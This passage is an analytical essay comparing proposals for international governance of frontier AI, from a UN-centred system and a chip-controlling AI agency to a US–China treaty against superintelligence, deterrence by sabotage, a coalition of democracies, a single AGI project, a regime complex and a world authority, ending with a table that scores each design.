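The General Assembly would mandate a new platform to coordinate the many UN bodies that already deal with AI. The Scientific Panel would help classify risks and give early warning. Experts would discuss routine risks, while ministers or heads of government would take up the gravest ones. International conventions would then gradually turn voluntary standards into legal duties. In an emergency, governments would follow procedures agreed in advance to suspend risky experiments, stop the use of a model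 or freeze flows of money.

The plan relies heavily on regular reviews that affect a country's reputation. A bad review might worry a government that wants to attract AI companies, but it's a weak penalty for one that expects a lasting military lead. The Assembly can only make recommendations, so it can't enforce the plan. The plan also condemns export controls and rule-making by "small cliques", much as China's ambassador does, which won't make Washington more willing to support it.

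Supporters can reply that modest reviews sometimes lead to stronger ones. Under the Convention on Nuclear Safety, one of the models the World Internet Conference recommends, governments examine each other's reports on their nuclear power plants but cannot punish one another. If governments got used to explaining how they control AI, a later request for inspections would be less of a shock.

In a stronger version of the UN-centred system, the Security Council would set up an AI inspectorate. The Council created an inspectorate for Iraq's chemical, biological and missile programmes in 1991, and its inspectors were at work within three months, but Iraq had just lost a war. AI inspectors would mainly inspect two permanent members of the Council, either of which could veto the inspectorate.

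### An AI agency with control over chips

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, by Haydn Belfield of the University of Cambridge, proposes an International AI Agency that would set safety standards, inspect members for compliance and help poorer members use AI. A separate Secure Chips Agreement would give states a reason to accept inspection, because the countries that produce the most advanced AI chips would sell them in large numbers only to states that complied with the agency's standards.

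A state could refuse to join, but it would lose access to the chips it needs to train frontier models. Stockpiling wouldn't help for long, because new chips make old ones uncompetitive within a few years.

The scheme needs few founding members because the companies that dominate the supply chain are in the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea. Many steps in the chain have only one to three suppliers. By comparison, the dual-use goods that nuclear exporters control each have between 6 and 59 manufacturers. The rules would cover about one in 400,000 chips, so they wouldn't affect phones or cars.

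Checks would start with a registry of who owns each chip, which six companies, including the chip designer Nvidia and the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC, could set up. Auditors could then visit a random sample. Later chips could help inspectors verify their location. An inspector's computer would send the chip a coded challenge and time the answer. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a chip 8,000 kilometres further away than its owner claims would answer about 80 milliseconds late. (Belfield's estimate of the delay for a chip diverted from Europe to China, a few microseconds, is far too small.) A cheat can delay the answer but can't make it travel faster than light, so a chip can't appear closer than it is.

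The agency would grow out of the national AI institutes and the summits. They would begin by comparing test results and checking whether companies had published what they promised, then move on to remote monitoring and trial inspections.

China is the main difficulty. Belfield thinks the agency would more likely begin without it, because of general hostility, Chinese anger at export controls and American fear of spies. But the agency couldn't reassure the American government about Chinese laboratories if its inspectors weren't allowed into them. Belfield answers that export controls already deny China the best chips, and his scheme would at least offer it a way to regain access.

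That offer will lose value as China's own chips improve. The threat of an embargo is also nearly useless against the United States. Taiwan, Japan and South Korea could in theory stop supplying American companies that broke the rules, but all three depend on the United States for their defence. The agreement would therefore have the most power over importers such as Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, which might resent it as many countries resent the privileges of the five nuclear-weapon states.

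### A treaty between the United States and China

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, begin with the two countries that Belfield's scheme has most trouble restraining. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian group that thinks building superintelligence (AI substantially smarter than people at every cognitive task) with present methods would probably end in catastrophe. Their treaty would stop its development, perhaps for decades, while researchers looked for a way to build it safely.

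MIRI's *Summary* (2026) summarizes a draft treaty of fifteen articles. The United States and China would form an Executive Council that decides only by unanimity, and other countries could join the treaty without a seat on it. A technical body would run inspections and update the limits. Its director-general could change an important limit in an emergency, but after 30 days the change would need the Council's approval.

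The main limits apply to the number of calculations used in training. Below 10²², developers would need no permission. From 10²² to 10²⁴, inspectors from both countries would have to approve the training and could watch it. Anything larger would be illegal, as would using more than 10²³ calculations to train an existing model further. By Belfield's figures, GPT-4, released in 2023, took about 2 × 10²⁵, so the treaty would ban training new models with even a tenth as many calculations. People could keep using existing models.

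Owners would have to move any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s into a monitored site. The H100 is an Nvidia chip, and 16 of them cost about $500,000 in 2025. The limit is this low because even 16 hidden chips could do a lot of computation over time. At about 10¹⁵ useful calculations a second each, they would do a total of 10²² in a week and 10²⁴ in two years.

Better training methods would make the hidden chips more dangerous. According to Scher and colleagues, the number of calculations needed to reach a given level of ability has been falling by a factor of three each year. After three more years at that rate, training would take one twenty-seventh as many calculations, and the 16 chips could do in four weeks what now takes two years. The treaty would therefore also ban research that makes training much more efficient. Scher and colleagues admit that restricting research is normally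 a bad idea. They would enforce the ban through interviews, whistleblowers and spying, and they think it is feasible because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do this research.

Any member could ask for an inspection at short notice, and the United States and China would also keep watching each other by their own means. Members could impose sanctions on anyone trying to build superintelligence and, as a last resort, launch cyberattacks or military strikes on the facility. A state that wanted to leave would have to give 12 months' notice and prove in that time that it couldn't build superintelligence afterwards.

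Under the unanimity rule, if inspectors accused China of cheating, the Council could confirm the violation only if China agreed. The UN Security Council has the same weakness, with five vetoes instead of two. MIRI's design partly avoids this problem by letting a member act on credible evidence and having the treaty's Council review any attack, but the review would also need both countries' votes. The treaty would restrain third countries effectively, but its two founders would still have to rely on threats to restrain each other.

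Tracking researchers and gathering chips into a few sites could also help an authoritarian government. Scher and colleagues reply that the present course is worse, because an unregulated race might leave one to ten people in control of superintelligence. That comparison is convincing only to people who expect superintelligence fairly soon.

*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) proposed a moratorium two years before MIRI did, borrowing from the nuclear and chemical weapons treaties. MIRI accepts that neither government is willing to sign, and adds a series of smaller steps. The two countries would first promise not to use AI against critical infrastructure, then set up secure channels and tell each other about large training runs, then test verification methods together. The warning channel agreed in September 2026 resembles part of the second step, but neither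 government has promised to announce its training runs.

Scher and colleagues think that even a 10% chance of extinction should be enough to persuade leaders, but the Trump administration evidently thinks the chance is much lower.

### Deterrence without an institution

If the founders of a treaty would have to rely on threats anyway, perhaps they could do without the treaty, as *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang ran the data company Scale AI at the time. They call the idea Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War. Any state that tried to dominate the others through AI would have to expect its rivals to sabotage the attempt.

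The threats would escalate from spying and covert sabotage to open cyberattacks, then strikes on data centres, and finally wider hostilities. One trigger Hendrycks has suggested is thousands of AI systems doing AI research with no people involved. Deterrence could begin at once because no parliament would have to ratify it, and Russia could take part without a frontier AI company of its own.

MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) tests the idea against seven conditions for successful deterrence and finds most of them doubtful. A foreign government can't easily see how far a laboratory has automated its research, and the laboratory can automate a little more each month without crossing an obvious line. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) also argues that a rival's progress is hard to observe.

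Sabotage may also fail to stop a determined rival. Developers can restore a damaged model from a saved copy. Even Stuxnet, the computer worm that wrecked Iranian centrifuges, probably affected only 11% of the centrifuges it could have. In the war games that MIRI describes, sabotage slowed both sides but didn't stop either. If a project loses three months in every six to attacks, two years of work takes four, but the project still finishes. A state that expects to dominate the world might accept that delay, so its rivals would have to threaten something worse, such as attacks unrelated to AI, and deterrence would begin to look like an ordinary path to war.

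Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that the dangers critics blame on deterrence come from the AI race itself. They argue that states would spy on and sabotage a threatening project even without a theory of deterrence, so it's better if states explain beforehand what would provoke them. The threshold needn't be exact. American generals, for example, have suggested that a devastating cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, and no rival has tested how devastating it would have to be. They add that delay is also useful if governments use the time to work on an agreement.

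Hendrycks and Khoja also see deterrence as a route to inspections, because a state that fears a mistaken attack has a reason to allow them. This is their best argument, but it runs into a problem MIRI had pointed out five months earlier. States would need good information to make precise threats, and precise threats to get that information. Hendrycks and Khoja would start with spies and add inspections later. The period in between would be dangerous because each side could hurt the other but couldn't yet see clearly what the other was doing.

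*Against racing to AGI* (2025) counts deterrence among the promising alternatives to a race, though it doubts that threats could stop progress permanently. It warns that if laboratories became very hard to hack or sabotage, rivals could threaten only missile attacks. Better security at AI companies, which nearly everyone recommends to prevent theft, could therefore make deterrence less stable.

In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford finds it unclear whether the original mutual sabotage proposal is a prediction or a recommendation. The difference matters for the UN because a prediction describes what powerful states will do if no institution restrains them, whereas a recommendation gives a few armed governments the right to judge everybody else, without giving the neighbours of a bombed data centre a say.

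### A coalition of democracies

In his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Dario Amodei of Anthropic proposed that an "entente" of democracies win the AI race rather than halt it. The coalition would secure its chip supplies, develop AI quickly and keep advanced chips from its adversaries. It would use AI to gain military superiority, then offer to share AI's benefits with countries that supported it. Amodei hoped that even adversaries might eventually find it better to join than to compete.

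Members could start by coordinating export controls, which they already do to some extent, so they wouldn't need a founding treaty. They would make decisions informally, and the United States would have by far the most influence. Nobody would inspect the members' own laboratories unless the members agreed to it among themselves.

Rivals have good reason to fear this plan. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that an attempt to gain total dominance through superintelligence could count as an act of war, and that an American promise to use it peacefully wouldn't reassure Russia. They quote Amodei's own view that "a temporary lead could be parlayed into a durable advantage". That prospect might make democracies want the lead, but it might also make China and Russia try almost anything to stop them from getting it.

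The coalition's lead might be too small for it to slow down safely. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that a Chinese company would catch up around six months into an American pause. The coalition would have about that long if it slowed down to solve a difficult safety problem.

Amodei could answer that a coalition doesn't rule out deals with rivals and may make them more likely, since a country that is behind has more reason to negotiate. His request to the Security Council for narrow agreements fits that view. But the country in the lead has less reason to negotiate, as Trump's remarks about not sharing American AI suggest.

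### A single international project

Another way to end the race to build advanced AI is to merge the competitors. In 2023 Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis proposed a Multinational AGI Consortium, or MAGIC. AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can match people at all cognitive tasks. The consortium would be the only body allowed to develop the most advanced AI, and its members would ban everyone else from trying.

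The philosopher William MacAskill gives a more detailed design in Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like*. He thinks most of the benefit comes from a monopoly on building AGI and from protection against the leading country becoming a dictatorship. A small group of democracies would found the project and vote in proportion to their shares, with the United States holding 52%. Members would ban frontier training outside the project and divide control of the computers and model weights so that no country could simply take them.

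With 52% of the votes, the United States could win any decision that needed a simple majority. If major decisions needed two thirds, it would need support from partners holding about 15%, and all the partners together could never outvote it. Congress might accept those terms, but they would do less to stop an American president from misusing the project.

MacAskill's model is Intelsat, which owned the first global network of communications satellites. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), which he wrote with Rose Hadshar, argues that Intelsat is a better model than the usual ones, the Manhattan Project and the physics laboratory CERN, because people will probably use AGI mainly for business. Intelsat started quickly. Eleven countries signed the interim agreement in August 1964, with an American company holding a 61% share, and the first satellite launched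 in April 1965.

The Soviet Union stayed out of Intelsat and founded a competitor, Intersputnik, in 1971. Having two satellite networks was harmless, but a second AGI project would create a race. The proposed AGI monopoly therefore depends on either admitting China or finding a way to stop it from building its own AGI. The founding group of democracies doesn't include China and has no way to stop it.

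Somebody could also steal the results. A reader commenting on *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* says it would be hard, if not impossible, to stop the technology spreading from a project with many member countries. MacAskill's answer is very strict security, and guarding one project should be easier than guarding half a dozen companies. But that project would hold the best model in the world, so a single theft would do more damage.

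### A regime complex

Some people favor a regime complex, a set of overlapping institutions with no single body above them, over choosing one of these designs. Robert Keohane and David Victor described climate policy this way in 2011 and argued that loosely connected institutions can adapt more easily than one comprehensive treaty. Emma Klein and Stewart Patrick of the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington research institute, applied the idea to AI in 2024.

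A regime complex already governs nuclear weapons. It consists of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the IAEA, an export control group, Security Council Resolution 1540 and, until recently, treaties between Washington and Moscow. In a similar arrangement for AI, the Scientific Panel could report on dangers, national institutes could test models, the United States and China could agree to limit the training of AI models, and the Security Council could require every state to outlaw the worst uses. Each body would have its own members and voting rule.

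Such a system can lose one part and survive, which is useful when a large member may withdraw at any time. Suppose four bodies each have an independent 20% chance of collapsing within ten years. The chance that all four collapse is only 0.16% (0.2⁴), but the chance that at least one does is 59%. If the four do the same job, the first figure is the relevant one and the system is very safe. If one body inspects, another sets rules and another enforces them, the failure of any of them could ruin the whole arrangement. (Their chances aren't really independent, since all four would depend on the same few governments.)

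The World Internet Conference complains that bilateral deals and regional blocs make international rules less coherent. A company could move to wherever the rules were weakest, and each institution could assume that another was dealing with a problem. Defenders of a regime complex can fairly reply that a single large institution would have the same gaps, because its members would refuse to fill them. The main risk is that having many institutions makes the gaps harder to notice.

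### A world authority

A world authority could, in principle, fill every gap. In *World Peace through World Law* (1958), the American lawyers Grenville Clark and Louis Sohn proposed a revised UN Charter that would give larger countries more seats in the Assembly, let the Assembly make binding laws on disarmament, and create an inspectorate and a standing police force. Countries would disband their armies in stages. Such an authority could ban an AI project or a pathogen experiment anywhere, so a laboratory couldn't escape the ban by moving abroad.

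A replacement created by amending the UN Charter would need the consent of all five permanent members of the Security Council. A world authority could also arise without consent. In *Thoughts on AGI and world government*, MacAskill and Hadshar (2026) ask what will happen after a company, country or coalition builds AGI. One answer is that the winner might gain a large enough advantage to dictate laws to everyone else.

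Fear of a world government is much older than AI. Immanuel Kant warned in 1795 that a universal monarchy would become a "soulless despotism" and then collapse into anarchy. The economist Bryan Caplan argued in 2008 that the example of freer countries has weakened totalitarian governments, whose people can see those countries and sometimes flee to them. A world state would have no freer neighbour, and it could use AI to watch its citizens more closely than any secret police could.

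Supporters would limit the authority to a short list of dangers and make its officials answerable to courts and voters. The European Union makes laws for 27 countries, often by majority vote, and hasn't become a tyranny, but its members can leave, as Britain did. A right to leave is the simplest protection against a world authority that abuses its power, though it would also let any country restart a forbidden project. MIRI's requirement of 12 months' notice before withdrawal is one attempt at a compromise. Nobody has found a rule that fully protects people from both abuse of power and forbidden projects.

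### The smallest group that covers 90%

Most of these designs need only some countries at the start. A rough way to identify those countries is to find the smallest group that covers about 90% of frontier developers, AI computing capacity and advanced chip manufacturing.

| What the group must cover | Smallest group | Main reason for doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developers | The United States and China | Google does much of its research in London, and France has ambitions |
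| AI computing capacity | The United States (about 75%) and China (about 15%) | The data are from March 2025 and come from a sample |
| Manufacture of the most advanced chips | Taiwan (92% in 2019) | The United States and China have expanded production since |

*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), by Konstantin Pilz and colleagues, provides the figures on computing capacity. Its dataset probably covers only 10 to 20% of the world's total. The figure for Taiwan comes from a 2021 report by the Boston Consulting Group and the American chip industry. Taiwan's share has probably fallen since then, but much of the new production is in the United States and China, which are in the group anyway.

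An agreement would therefore need three participants: the United States, China and Taiwan. If it also controlled the main supplies for making chips, it would add the Netherlands, whose company ASML is the only maker of the most advanced chip-printing machines; South Korea, for memory; and Japan, for materials and equipment. That would make six participants, compared with the UN's 193 member states.

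Taiwan, one of the three, isn't a member of the UN. China claims it as its own territory and wouldn't sign a treaty with it as an equal. But IAEA inspectors work at Taiwan's nuclear sites under an arrangement that includes the United States, even though Taiwan isn't a member of the agency. AI inspectors could work at TSMC's factories under a similar arrangement.

The 10% of computing capacity outside the agreement would become dangerous as training methods improved. If they keep improving threefold each year, outsiders who pooled their machines could do in about 2.1 years what now takes all the world's AI computers (3²·¹ is about 10). Scher and colleagues similarly expect that an unenforced pact between the United States and China would hold for perhaps a couple of years before the next country caught up. A small group can start an agreement, but it would need to recruit other countries or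 control chip exports to them almost immediately, starting with those buying chips quickly, such as the Gulf states.

Counting chips and developers also misses stolen models and models with public weights. People in any country can run these models on modest equipment and remove their safeguards.

The group of three would be close to useless for governing engineered pathogens. In 2023, the research project Global BioLabs counted 69 maximum-containment laboratories in 27 countries, including those planned or under construction, and many risky experiments take place in ordinary laboratories. Nuclear weapons need another group, since the United States and Russia own nearly 90% of the warheads. A single group governing all three technologies would need too many members to stay small.

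### The designs compared

Some of the proposed replacements would share the UN's defects. MIRI's Executive Council would set its budget by unanimity, so either founder could stop the inspections by refusing to approve it. Belfield's agency would struggle if it relied on dues, as the OPCW has. The coalition and the single project would escape Chinese and Russian vetoes but depend on American policy even more than the UN does. Deterrence doesn't depend on dues or votes, but no neutral party could tell whether an accusation was true.

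In the table, 2 means the design could do the task well if it worked as its supporters intend, 1 means partly and 0 means hardly at all. For speed, 2 means the design could do useful work within two years, 1 within about ten, and 0 only later. The scores are judgements, and adding them up would be a mistake, because a good score for establishing facts can't make up for having no way to catch cheats.

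| Design | Facts | Rules | Verification | Enforcement | Emergencies | Speed | Legitimacy among excluded states | Place of the UN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN-centred system | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | None excluded | In charge |
| AI agency with a chips agreement | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | Could receive the agency's reports, as it does the IAEA's |
| US–China treaty | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 | Mostly replaced, though members could appeal to the Security Council |
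| Deterrence | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 | Replaced |
| Coalition of democracies | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 0 | Replaced |
| Single project | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | Replaced |
| Regime complex | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | Does part of the work |
| World authority | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 | None excluded, but some might be forced in | Transformed or replaced |
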